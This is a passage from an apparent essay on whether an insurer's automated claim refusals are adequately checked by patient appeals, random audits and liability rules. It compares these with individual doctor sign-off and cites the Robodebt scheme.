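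This arrangement is weak because it relies on patients to appeal. Suppose a wrongly refused patient is twice as likely to appeal as the average patient. Only about three of the day's 12 wrong refusals would then reach a doctor, no more than the hurried doctor caught. The insurer could reduce the problem by sending her the most dangerous refusals without waiting for an appeal, and by checking a random sample of the rest. Patients who compare their experiences can also find problems that experts miss. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, the computer scientist Motahhare Eslami describes users who discovered harms that formal audits had overlooked.

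Liability also depends on wrongful refusals being discovered. If only a quarter of them come to light, the insurer pays for only a quarter of the harm it causes and has too little reason to prevent the rest. A regulator could use a random sample of files to estimate the total harm and charge the insurer for all of it, but the insurer would still have to identify the harmed patients to compensate them.

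Susienka would object that no person has considered the patient before the insurer refuses him. This is true, but a doctor with two minutes for the case may not have considered him either, and the patient is less likely to appeal if he believes she has. The objection is stronger against an insurer that could afford five doctors but drops the doctor's signature to save money.

No published study seems to compare this arrangement with individual sign-off. Robodebt, which had no reviewer for most of its debts, shows what can happen when an organisation adopts only half of the arrangement. People had to disprove debts that the department had never properly established, and the government took years to repay them. Under the full arrangement, the department would have had to suspend each disputed debt until somebody had looked at the payslips.
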